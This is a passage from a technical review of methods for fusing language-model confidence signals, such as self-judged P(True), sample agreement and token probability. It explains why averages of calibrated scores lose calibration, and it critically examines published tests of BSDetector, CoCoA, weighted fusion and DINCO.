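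Without labelled claims, equal weights are a reasonable default for scores of similar quality. Krüger shows that equal weights are optimal when all the forecasts have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same amount. Two forecasts form only one pair, so they always meet the condition on disagreement. Forecasters have long found simple averages hard to beat. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1993 remark that simple averages seem to do as well as more elaborate methods, or better. But those averages usually combine forecasts from several experts, so the finding may not apply to a small model, whose ratings can be far worse than its agreement scores.

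In principle, weights that vary from claim to claim can do better than fixed ones. Krüger proves that weights based on more information, such as the forecasts themselves, never do worse if they use it optimally. AdjustedAlpha bases its weight on the two scores, but it always shifts weight towards the lower one. If the higher score is more often right when the two disagree, that shift makes the combined score worse, so the proof doesn't guarantee that AdjustedAlpha will do at least as well as fixed weights.

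### Why an average of calibrated scores is not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts, each with nonzero weight, is never calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its values are too far from 0 and 1.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and two signals each score every claim either 0.8 or 0.2. Each signal gives 0.8 to 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their errors are independent. The table shows the results of averaging the two scores.

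| Scores | Share of claims | Average score | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

The 94% comes from multiplying odds. Before either signal, the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1. A score of 0.8 multiplies them by 4, because true claims get this score four times as often as false ones. Two such scores multiply the odds by 16, and odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Averaging the scores gives 0.8, which would be correct if the second signal only repeated the first.

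The average is still the better score, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for each signal, and a Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.160. But its ECE is 0.096, while each signal's is zero, so someone who looked only at ECE would reject the average even though it contains considerably more information than either signal.

A measure from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, leads to a short proof of the theorem. A claim with a probability c of being true has an expected squared error of c(1 − c) when its score is c. A calibrated score should therefore have a Brier score equal to the mean of c(1 − c). The measure subtracts this expected value from the actual Brier score:

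O(C) = Brier(C) − mean of C(1 − C)

A positive value indicates overconfidence, a negative value indicates underconfidence, and a calibrated score has a value of zero. Averaging affects both terms. It lowers the Brier score by α(1 − α)D, as shown earlier, and raises the mean of C(1 − C) by the same amount, compared in each case with the weighted average for A and B. Together, these changes give

O(C) = αO(A) + (1 − α)O(B) − 2α(1 − α)D

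If A and B are both calibrated, O(A) and O(B) are zero. O(C) is then negative unless A and B always agree, so their average C is underconfident and therefore not calibrated. Krüger finds the same factor of two for all kernel scores. Disagreement between A and B makes the average perform better than either of them, but it also pulls the average's values towards the middle, which makes it underconfident.

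Averaging does preserve a weaker property: if A and B each have a mean equal to the share of claims that are true, so does any weighted average of them. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves a related result for global calibration, which is weaker than calibration at every score. In the example, the average has a mean of 0.5 and half the claims are true, although its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are both miscalibrated.

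With independent errors and calibrated scores, the correct way to combine two scores is to multiply their odds and divide by the odds that a claim is true before either score is known:

joint odds = odds(A) · odds(B) / odds(base rate)

For the Brandt claim, the odds are 9 for P(True) and 2/3 for the support, and their product is 6. If half of all claims are true, the joint odds are 6 and the probability is 0.86. If 85% are true, the base odds are about 5.7 and the probability is only 0.51. When most claims are true, a support of 0.4 is strong evidence against a claim, and a P(True) of 0.9 is only weak evidence for it. The average is 0.65 in both cases because it ignores the base rate.

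P(True) and agreement rarely have independent errors because they come from the same model, so a misconception can raise both. If the second signal in the example were an exact copy of the first, the correct combined value for two scores of 0.8 would be their average, 0.8. If their errors partly overlapped, the correct value would usually lie between 0.8 and 0.94, and finding it would require labelled claims.

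### Averaging overconfident scores

The theorem applies to calibrated scores, but the raw scores of language models are often overconfident. When both scores are overconfident, O(A) and O(B) are positive, and subtracting 2α(1 − α)D moves the average's overconfidence toward zero. If the disagreement D is large enough, the average becomes underconfident.

Averaging can improve an overconfident score even when the other score contains no information. In the first section's example, five of the ten claims have scores of 0.9 and five have scores of 0.7. Averaging each score with a constant 0.5 changes them to 0.7 and 0.6. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.225 and ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, but AUROC stays at 0.71.

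In general, averaging a score A with a constant 0.5, using the best weight, improves its Brier score whenever O(A) is positive. An average of P(True) and agreement can therefore have a lower Brier score than either one without containing any more information about which claims are true. A fair test would compare the average with recalibrated versions of the two scores.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure O, which is exactly zero for the averaged scores even though they are miscalibrated. The claims scored 0.7 are true 80% of the time, and the claims scored 0.6 are true 40% of the time. The underconfidence in the first group cancels the overconfidence in the second.

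### Recalibrating after fusion

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect in neural networks that classify images. They trained several networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and averaged the networks' probabilities for each category. They recalibrated with a single temperature, either for each network before averaging or for the average itself.

| Recalibration | ECE of single networks | ECE of their average |
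|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Before averaging | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| After averaging | – | 0.034 |

The uncorrected networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration. When each network was already well calibrated, averaging increased ECE about sixfold. Recalibrating after averaging gave the average its lowest ECE and Brier score. Rahaman and Thiery call this order "pool-then-calibrate".

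In these tests, averaging also changed the predicted categories and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%, which widened the gap between accuracy and confidence. Combining two scores for the same claim does not change whether the claim is true, so the exact figures do not carry over to language models. Averaging still causes a loss of calibration there, because that loss follows from the algebra.

The researchers also tried applying one shared temperature to all the networks before averaging, chosen so that the average would be calibrated. This worked about as well as recalibrating after averaging. The chosen temperature left each network slightly overconfident, which compensated for the underconfidence that averaging introduced. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* states that only an ensemble's final prediction needs to be well calibrated.

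Applying a temperature T to a score between 0 and 1 raises its odds to the power 1/T. A temperature below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5, and the best temperature in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments was consistently below 1. In the example with two signals, T = 0.5 squares the odds. An average of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 16, so the corrected score is 0.94. The same temperature turns 0.2 into 0.06 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This correction makes the average perfectly calibrated and lowers its Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118.

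Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average with a beta transform, which passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The function has two parameters, and they fit these to past forecasts. With both parameters at 3, the transform is

10C³ − 15C⁴ + 6C⁵

which also turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06. Unequal parameters allow it to correct high and low scores by different amounts. Ranjan and Gneiting applied the method to forecasts of rain that combined a statistical model with the US National Weather Service. For the inflated scores of a language model, the transform might need to lower the average instead of pushing it outwards, and it can do that too.

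Fitting a temperature takes little data. Rahaman and Thiery used only 50 labelled examples for some of their image datasets, and methods with many parameters overfitted such small sets. However, *CALQA* (2026), which deals with choosing among weighted combinations of forecasts, notes that fitted corrections restore calibration but need refitting for each configuration. For a language model, changing α, the number of samples or the sampling temperature could make the old correction wrong.

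Recalibrating each score before fusion can still be useful, because it affects how much each score influences the ranking. Suppose one claim has a P(True) of 0.9997 and an agreement of 0.50, and another has 0.993 and 0.55. An equal-weight average ranks the second claim higher, at 0.77 against 0.75, since the two values of P(True) are almost the same. Recalibrating P(True) with a temperature of 2.5 changes those values to 0.96 and 0.88, and the first claim then ranks higher, at 0.73 against 0.71. Temperature can therefore change the AUROC of the average, even though it leaves the AUROC of P(True) unchanged. Normalising P(True) over rival answers before averaging changes its influence in a similar way.

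Logistic regression, which Gabriel and Wang used to combine first-token confidence with agreement, can choose the weights and recalibrate in one step:

log-odds(C) = w₀ + w₁ · log-odds(A) + w₂ · log-odds(B)

The regression fits the three constants to labelled claims. For calibrated scores with independent errors, w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and w₀ is minus the log-odds of the base rate, which reproduces the rule of multiplying odds. If B is a copy of A, the two weights add up to 1 and w₀ is 0, so the formula returns the original score. With enough labelled claims, the regression can therefore estimate how much the two scores overlap, whereas a fixed average relies on an assumption about the overlap. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 must first be moved slightly inwards, because a support of 0 out of 20, for example, has infinitely negative log-odds.

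## Tests of simple combinations

A good test of a combined score compares it with the better of its two component scores on the same answers, and measures ranking as well as calibration. Many published comparisons use a weaker baseline or change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the second score contributed.

### Showing the judge the samples

Kadavath and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence without a formula by putting sampled answers into the P(True) prompt. For Ilse Brandt's birthplace, such a prompt might list Graz, Vienna, Vienna, Linz and Graz, followed by the question of whether Graz is correct. The model then determines how much the disagreement affects its confidence.

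A model does not necessarily make good use of the list of sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues included the samples in their P(True) prompt, yet semantic entropy, which groups the samples and applies a formula, ranked answers better on average than P(True) did.

### Votes weighted by stated confidence

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* proposed another early combination, in which the model states a confidence with every sampled answer and each answer counts in proportion to that confidence:

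C = total confidence of the samples giving the majority answer / total confidence of all samples

Suppose three samples answer Graz with a confidence of 0.9 and two answer Vienna with 0.5. Graz scores 2.7/3.7, or 0.73, instead of the 0.60 from a plain count. If the model had stated 0.9 for Vienna too, the score would be 0.60 again, so the weighting adds little when a model rates nearly every answer near the top of the scale. The formula also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so five identical answers score 1 even if the model gave each a confidence of 0.2.

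*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on Llama 3.2 3B with five samples per question. The paper compared the rule with a single stated confidence and, on two datasets, with the average similarity in meaning among five samples. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

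| Dataset | One stated confidence | Weighted votes | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.168 / 0.636 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.113 / 0.746 | 0.149 / 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.233 / 0.690 | 0.134 / 0.793 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 / 0.548 | 0.145 / 0.736 | – |

Weighted votes ranked answers much better than a single stated confidence on SQuAD and GSM8K, but agreement alone did even better on both datasets where the researchers tested it, so most of the improvement seems to come from the votes rather than the weights. The methods also scored somewhat different answers, because voting can replace the model's first answer. On GSM8K, single answers were 65.1% accurate and majority answers were 78.1% accurate.

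Some of the ECE figures cannot be right as published. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because it uses absolute values, so errors in different bins cannot cancel. For weighted votes on GSM8K, the average confidence was 0.470 and the accuracy was 0.781, so ECE should be at least 0.311, but the reported value is 0.145. The agreement scores on SQuAD have the same problem. The AUROC figures are safer to use here.

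### BSDetector

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector, their weighted average of agreement and self-judgement, on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a set of commonsense questions (CSQA) and TriviaQA. BSDetector had a higher AUROC than either simple agreement or self-judgement in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

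However, simple agreement is a weak baseline because it lacks two other features of BSDetector. BSDetector asks the model to reason step by step when collecting samples, and it compares the samples with the original answer using an exact match as well as an entailment model. Chen and Mueller also removed each of these features from the full method. The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Dataset | Simple agreement | Self-judgement | BSDetector without step-by-step samples | BSDetector without exact match | BSDetector |
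|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

Both features helped on every dataset. Chen and Mueller did not test the full method without self-judgement, so they did not directly measure what fusion adds. On the mathematics problems, self-judgement was a good score by itself, so it probably contributed. It can hardly explain BSDetector's AUROC of 0.867 for Text-Davinci-003 on GSM8K, where self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.521, close to chance, and simple agreement had 0.614.

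The step-by-step samples are the more likely explanation. BSDetector scores the model's answer to the user's original prompt, with no added instruction to reason. On GSM8K, these answers were correct 12.5% of the time for Text-Davinci-003 and 47.5% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Samples with written reasoning are probably more accurate, so BSDetector is checking the original answer against five better ones. That is a sensible way to find errors, but it doesn't measure whether the model repeats itself.

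The method of comparing answers matters about as much. A simple measure of word overlap raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but lowered it from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA. Doubling the samples from five to ten changed AUROC by 0.01 or less, except on CSQA, where it rose by 0.033. Chen and Mueller write that simple agreement remains worse even with twice as many samples, but the figures they cite are for BSDetector itself. They did not measure ECE or the Brier score, so their results concern only ranking.

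### Political statements

Rivera and colleagues adapted BSDetector for a test of GPT-4 on political statements from the LIAR dataset. About 67% of the model's truth ratings were correct once the researchers reduced them to true or false. In a second prompt, they showed GPT-4 its analysis and rating and asked how certain it was. They combined this stated confidence with each of six scores based on ten sampled ratings, and chose the weights by cross-validation.

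Their best sampling score, SampleAvgDev, is the average distance of the ratings from 50, rescaled from 0 to 1. It measures how extreme the ratings are, not how well they agree. Ten ratings of 90 have an average distance of 40, and so do five ratings of 90 mixed with five of 10, although the second set is split evenly between true and false.

| Score | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| SampleAvgDev | 0.139 | 0.291 |
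| Stated confidence, second prompt | 0.260 | 0.319 |
| Combination, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.334 |

All six combinations had a lower ECE than either of the methods they combined. But their Brier scores ranged from 0.316 to 0.334, far worse than the score of about 0.22 that a constant confidence of 0.67 would get. The Brier scores therefore do not support the conclusion Rivera and colleagues draw from the ECE results, that hybrid methods are superior.

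The Brier score of the best combination is also impossible for a plain average of the two scores above it. By the Brier identity in the previous section, the average's Brier score can't exceed the weighted mean of the two individual Brier scores, which is 0.9 × 0.291 + 0.1 × 0.319, or 0.294. The fall in ECE is suspicious too. A weight of 0.1 on stated confidence moves each score by only a tenth of the difference between the two. Lowering ECE by 0.063 would therefore take an average difference of around 0.63, and most of the stated confidences were between 0.7 and 0.9. The scaling or the set of statements presumably changed between the tests, so the drop in ECE from 0.139 to 0.076 is poor evidence for fusion.

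### Fusing scores for atomic claims

The best evidence for combining discriminative and generative confidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their datasets contain 500 people, 1,140 questions and 7,917 entities, each of which yields many claims, and they report results for the generative score alone as well as for the combinations. An earlier version of the paper lists the weights in their average as 0.7 for the generative score and 0.3 for the discriminative score. Each cell gives ECE first and AUROC second.

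| Model | Method | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GEN-BINARY | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| | Weighted average | 0.109 / 0.844 | 0.033 / 0.799 | 0.051 / 0.870 |
| Mistral-7B | GEN-BINARY | 0.137 / 0.819 | 0.084 / 0.801 | 0.127 / 0.813 |
| | Weighted average | 0.106 / 0.847 | 0.055 / 0.821 | 0.123 / 0.844 |
| Qwen2-7B | GEN-BINARY | 0.109 / 0.838 | 0.063 / 0.819 | 0.095 / 0.825 |
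| | Weighted average | 0.107 / 0.848 | 0.026 / 0.828 | 0.068 / 0.843 |

The weighted average had a higher AUROC than GEN-BINARY in all nine comparisons, by 0.023 on average. Lower scores alone can't raise AUROC, so the discriminative scores must have contributed information about which claims were true. The Brier score also improved in all nine, by 0.011 on average. ECE improved in eight and got slightly worse for Llama 3 8B on biographies.

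Some of the gain in AUROC may come from breaking ties. With 20 samples, GEN-BINARY can take only 21 values, and many claims probably share a score of 0 or 1. More samples would also break some ties. The researchers' hardware could generate seven or eight more samples in the half hour that discriminative scoring takes, but nobody has tested whether those would help as much. By lowering sampling noise, they would reduce the Brier score by at most about 0.0035, much less than the average improvement.

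The choice of rule had much more effect on ECE than on AUROC. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Rule | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.062 / 0.832 | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.090 / 0.858 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.098 / 0.840 | 0.041 / 0.796 | 0.056 / 0.870 |
| Product | 0.074 / 0.841 | 0.134 / 0.796 | 0.115 / 0.870 |
| Weighted average | 0.109 / 0.844 | 0.033 / 0.799 | 0.051 / 0.870 |

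On WildHallu, the product, the harmonic mean and the weighted average all had an AUROC of 0.870, but the product's ECE was about twice that of the others. The product gives the lowest scores of the four rules, which helps calibration on biographies, where about half the claims are false, and hurts it on LongFact, where most are true. Choosing a rule by its ECE would therefore mostly mean choosing how far to lower the scores, which recalibration could do directly.

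Fusion did not always improve ranking either. For Qwen2-7B, the minimum, the harmonic mean and the product all had a lower AUROC than GEN-BINARY alone on both biographies and LongFact. Of these four rules, only the weighted average beat GEN-BINARY in every test.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged the fused scores over whole responses, the results were again better for ranking than for calibration. The rank correlation between a response's confidence and its share of true claims rose in eight of nine comparisons. But for Llama 3 8B on biographies, response-level ECE worsened from 0.056 with GEN-BINARY to 0.109 with the weighted average.

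### A worked example, and the rules that penalise disagreement

The earlier version of the paper illustrates the benefit of fusion with a response about Hoag's Object, a galaxy, written by Mistral 7B. These are the five claims it shows:

| Claim | True? | 0-to-10 rating, rescaled | GEN-BINARY | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is also known as NGC 2623 | No | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| It is an irregular galaxy | No | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
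| It is 23 million light-years from Earth | No | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| It was discovered in 1950 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Its form is still a subject of research | Yes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On these claims, the weighted average has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.22 for the ratings and the 0.20 for GEN-BINARY. Its AUROC is 0.67, the same as for the ratings and lower than the 0.83 for GEN-BINARY, because it ranks the true discovery date below two false claims. Five hand-picked claims are not enough to judge the method in general, but they show that a combination can improve the Brier score while ranking claims less well.

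The revised version of the study adds AdjustedAlpha and DampedFusion, the two rules that lower a score when its components disagree. For Llama 3 8B, AdjustedAlpha cut ECE on biographies to 0.041, and one of the revised study's rules raised AUROC on WildHallu to 0.883. The plain average had already raised that AUROC from 0.820 to 0.870, so the extra gain is modest. The new rules also don't give the best result on every measure and dataset.

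The example constants in the paper are too small to explain the drop in ECE. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the Brier identity implies that the mean squared difference between the two scores was about 0.18 on biographies. AdjustedAlpha lowers the average score by γ times this amount, so a γ of 0.1 would lower it by only 0.018. ECE was 0.068 lower than with the plain average, and a drop that large would need a γ of nearly 0.4 or a different starting weight. Without the tuned values, other researchers can't check which explanation is right.

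Zhang and colleagues used labelled validation claims to tune the fusion rules but did not recalibrate GEN-BINARY by itself. A temperature fitted to the same labels might have improved GEN-BINARY's ECE as much as fusion did. They also give no confidence intervals. Sampling error should be small with so many claims, but claims from the same response are not independent. Finally, they paired GEN-BINARY with different discriminative methods for different models. If they chose each partner because it did well on the test data, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

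The paper reports that combining two methods from the same family does not improve calibration. That result would be a useful control for gains from averaging alone, but neither version of the paper gives figures for it. The earlier version refers readers to an appendix, but the fusion tables there only list combinations across the two families.

### Token probability combined with agreement

A related group of methods replaces the model's judgement with the probability of the words it wrote. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two forms of uncertainty:

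U = −ln P(answer) · (1/K) · Σᵢ (1 − similarityᵢ)

Here K is the number of samples, and similarityᵢ is how close sample i is in meaning to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried other measures for the first factor, such as perplexity, which corrects the probability for length.

Multiplying uncertainties has the opposite effect from multiplying confidences, because the product is low if either uncertainty is low. An answer that every sample repeats therefore gets a combined uncertainty of zero, however improbable its wording and even if it is wrong. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the higher of the two uncertainties when mistakes have serious consequences, which would reduce the number of accepted answers.

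Vashurin and colleagues found that adding the factors worked less well than multiplying them. A difference in scale may explain this. For a long summary, −ln P might be 20, while the average dissimilarity cannot exceed 1. Raising the dissimilarity from 0.1 to 0.9 then changes the sum from 20.1 to 20.9, but changes the product from 2 to 18.

They tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on question answering, translation and summarization. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the most uncertain ones are removed, up to half of all answers. The ratio is 0 when answers are removed at random and 1 when the ranking is perfect.

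CoCoA improved on the token-probability score it started from in 53 of 54 comparisons, across three versions of the score, three models, three kinds of task and two ways of choosing the answer. The exception was perplexity on Llama's summaries, where the ratio was 0.458 for perplexity alone and 0.450 for the combination. In most cases, CoCoA also did better than its agreement factor alone. These results are good evidence that token probabilities and agreement contain different information about quality. Gabriel and Wang's regression on first-token confidence and agreement supports the same conclusion.

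Older hybrids did worse than perplexity on Llama's most probable sampled answers to questions. Perplexity had a ratio of 0.532, compared with 0.479 for SAR and 0.397 for semantic entropy, which both pool the probabilities of similar samples. Vashurin and colleagues give two reasons. Pooled probabilities are unstable because a model can assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, and averaging over all the samples measures uncertainty about the question rather than about the particular answer. But when Llama generated its answers by always picking the most probable next token, SAR did better than perplexity, at 0.414 compared with 0.381.

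### When a combination only shifts the average

The prediction rejection ratio depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so it cannot show whether CoCoA is calibrated. To measure calibration for Llama 3.2 3B, Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled both the sequence likelihood and CoCoA to run from 0 to 1, with the lowest uncertainty in the test set becoming a confidence of 1 and the 98th percentile becoming 0. This scaling does not make the result a probability. The arrows in the table go from sequence likelihood to CoCoA.

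| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.587 → 0.652 | 0.203 → 0.160 | 0.673 → 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.780 → 0.832 | 0.122 → 0.062 | 0.836 → 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.652 → 0.687 | 0.147 → 0.167 | 0.841 → 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.68–0.69 | 0.646 → 0.652 | 0.104 → 0.081 | 0.838 → 0.786 |

Average confidence rose on all four datasets. ECE improved on the three where likelihood had been underconfident on average and got worse on TriviaQA, where it had been overconfident, so the changes in ECE mostly follow the shift in average confidence. There is little sign in the AUROC results that the combination added information. AUROC rose by 0.014 and 0.008 on two datasets of 500 and 310 questions, stayed the same on TriviaQA and fell by 0.052 on GSM8K.

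Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, but recommend likelihood when ranking matters most. The loss on GSM8K may be due to the entailment model they used to compare answers, since such models can be unreliable on very short answers.

Chauhan's counts from June 2026 allow a rough check of combining P(True) with agreement. When each score is reduced to high or low, each has an AUROC of about 0.75, and counting how many of the two are high gives 0.81. The exact scores have AUROCs of 0.791 for P(True) and 0.810 for the best consistency score, so adding the two reduced scores was no better than using the best exact consistency score alone. Chauhan also set the thresholds for high and low on the same answers used for this check.

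Except in these two 2026 papers, all the tests in this section used models from 2024 or earlier, and the full tests of P(True) or ratings against agreement used small models. In the Atomic Calibration study, ratings ranked claims better in larger models, while GEN-BINARY ranked them worse, so the best weights for a newer, larger model could be quite different from 0.7 and 0.3.

### What people can do with the combined scores

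One use of a confidence score is to withhold doubtful answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues kept only the answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, kept answers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0% | 90.9% | 32.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.0% | 96.0% | 72.3% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 87.1% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 89.2% | 38.8% |

The filter discarded about a quarter of the correct answers on TriviaQA, half on GSM8K and more than 60% on BoolQ. The researchers did not apply the same filter with sequence likelihood, which ranked answers equally well on TriviaQA and better on GSM8K, so the gains in accuracy can't be credited to fusion.

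Chen and Mueller used BSDetector to choose the best of five answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 47.5% to 69.4%. The gains in the other seven tests ranged from 0.5 to 6.7 percentage points. The method took ten times as much computation as a single answer, which was the only baseline they compared it with. A majority vote among the step-by-step samples would be a better baseline, since it also uses the extra reasoning and needs no self-judgement.

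BSDetector also scored GPT-4's verdicts on other models' answers to TriviaQA questions, 83.7% of which were correct. When people rechecked the verdicts with the lowest BSDetector scores, the resulting grades were more accurate than when they rechecked the same number at random. The scores are therefore informative, but a simpler score might have picked out the same verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues used their fused claim scores to reject answers, choose among models and rebuild responses from trusted claims. They compared the results with semantic entropy at most, never with GEN-BINARY alone, so any benefit could come from scoring individual claims rather than from fusion. Choosing among models also requires scores that are comparable across models. If one model's scores are too high, its responses will be chosen too often.

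Rebuilding a response depends on the ranking of claims within that response. In the Hoag's Object example, a threshold of 0.39 on the weighted average would remove the correct discovery date and keep two of the three false claims.

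## Correcting self-judgement with rival answers before combining

The combinations tested so far use the model's self-judgement uncorrected, even when almost every answer gets a high score. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), a method that corrects the self-judgement first. DINCO asks the model to judge several rival answers as well as its own. If the model accepts most of the rivals too, its acceptance of the original answer means little, so DINCO lowers the score. It then averages the corrected score with self-consistency. The paper appeared in September 2025 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

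### Why a model accepts incompatible answers

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 had to say how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered two, but the correct answer is three. Wang and Stengel-Eskin then showed it each whole number from 1 to 10 separately and asked how confident it was that the number was correct. It gave 100% for eight of the numbers and 80% for the other two.

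They call this suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a subject becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. This may be rational, since each prompt mentions a different number and the mention could be weak evidence for that number. But at most one of the ten numbers can be right, so the scores can't be used as probabilities without correction. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests confidence methods by checking whether the scores for all possible answers to a question add up to 1. Shares of sampled answers always do, but scores from separate judgements may not.

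To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used Qwen3-8B to compute P(True) for ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If P(True) reliably reflected the model's lack of knowledge, the ten values should have summed to nearly 0 when its main answer was wrong. They did for some questions, but for others the total was very high. Both the mean and the median total were higher when the main answer was wrong than when it was right. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, so a high total suggests that the main answer may be wrong but doesn't establish it.

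*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides independent evidence. Six open models judged each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. A model's confidence across the four options should total 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the elicitation method. It averaged between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer.

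The researchers call this difference "ownership bias" and also found it in GPT-5.2. It is a separate source of inflation, and changing the prompt can reduce it. DINCO's standard prompt already presents each answer as a "candidate answer" instead of the model's own, so DINCO probably corrects mostly the inflation that remains.

### How DINCO corrects the score

The correction assumes that suggestibility multiplies the model's confidence in every answer to a question by about the same factor. If the undistorted confidences in a full set of incompatible answers add up to 1, the inflated ones add up to that factor, so dividing each of them by their total removes the inflation.

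DINCO first needs a set of rival answers. Independent samples would mostly repeat the most likely answer, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin use beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers and returns distinct results. Commercial models rarely offer beam search. If they provide token probabilities, the researchers find places where the model nearly chose a different token and have it complete the answer from that token. Otherwise, they ask the model for a list of candidate answers. For a claim from a biography, they ask for a similar but false statement, such as one with a different birthplace.

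The model then judges each answer in a separate prompt, whereas Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses with probabilities in one reply. A model that sees all the candidates together can make its probabilities add up to 1 by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO is meant to detect.

Suppose a model assigns a P(True) of 0.9 to the claim that Ilse Brandt was born in Graz, while the rival answers get 0.6 (Vienna) and 0.5 (Linz). These add up to 2.0, so the corrected score for Graz is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. If the self-consistency of Graz is 0.4, DINCO gives (0.45 + 0.40)/2, or 0.425. Without the correction, the average would be 0.65.

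This calculation works only if the rivals are really different answers. If the list also contained "Graz, Austria" with a score of 0.9, counting it as a rival would reduce the corrected score to 0.31, although it supports the original answer. An entailment model therefore gives each rival r two weights:

uniqueness(r) = 1 / Σ P(r′ entails r), summed over all rivals r′, including r

contradiction(r) = the average probability that r and the original answer contradict each other, checked in both directions

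Two rivals with the same meaning get a uniqueness of about ½ each, so together they count once. "Graz, Austria" gets a contradiction weight near 0 and drops out. The corrected score for an answer a is

corrected(a) = P(a) / max(1, P(a) + Σ uniqueness(r) · contradiction(r) · P(r))

where P is the model's P(True) for each answer. Because the divisor is never less than 1, the correction can only lower a score. Without this limit, an answer with a P(True) of 0.3 and no plausible rivals would be divided by 0.3 and end up with a score of 1.

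In an example from TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case. It answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and a stash of drugs. Two rival answers, both versions of a jar of pickles, counted as one. Dividing 1.00 by the weighted total of 5.91 gave a corrected score of 0.17. The reference answer was "A machine gun", so this score was arguably too low for "A gun", but it reflected how poorly the model distinguished that answer from its rivals.

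The correction does not help when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives its wrong answer a P(True) near 1 and every rival a P(True) near 0, the total is about 1 and the score stays high. The correction can also penalise correct answers when a question has several. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies such questions. If a model names helium as a noble gas and gives both helium and krypton a P(True) of 0.95, helium's corrected score is 0.5 unless the entailment model classifies the two answers as compatible.

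### Why self-consistency is still included

Wang and Stengel-Eskin add self-consistency because of the generator-validator gap. In their TriviaQA test, mentioned earlier, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate out of ten candidates was also the one it gave the highest P(True) in 592 of 1,000 cases.

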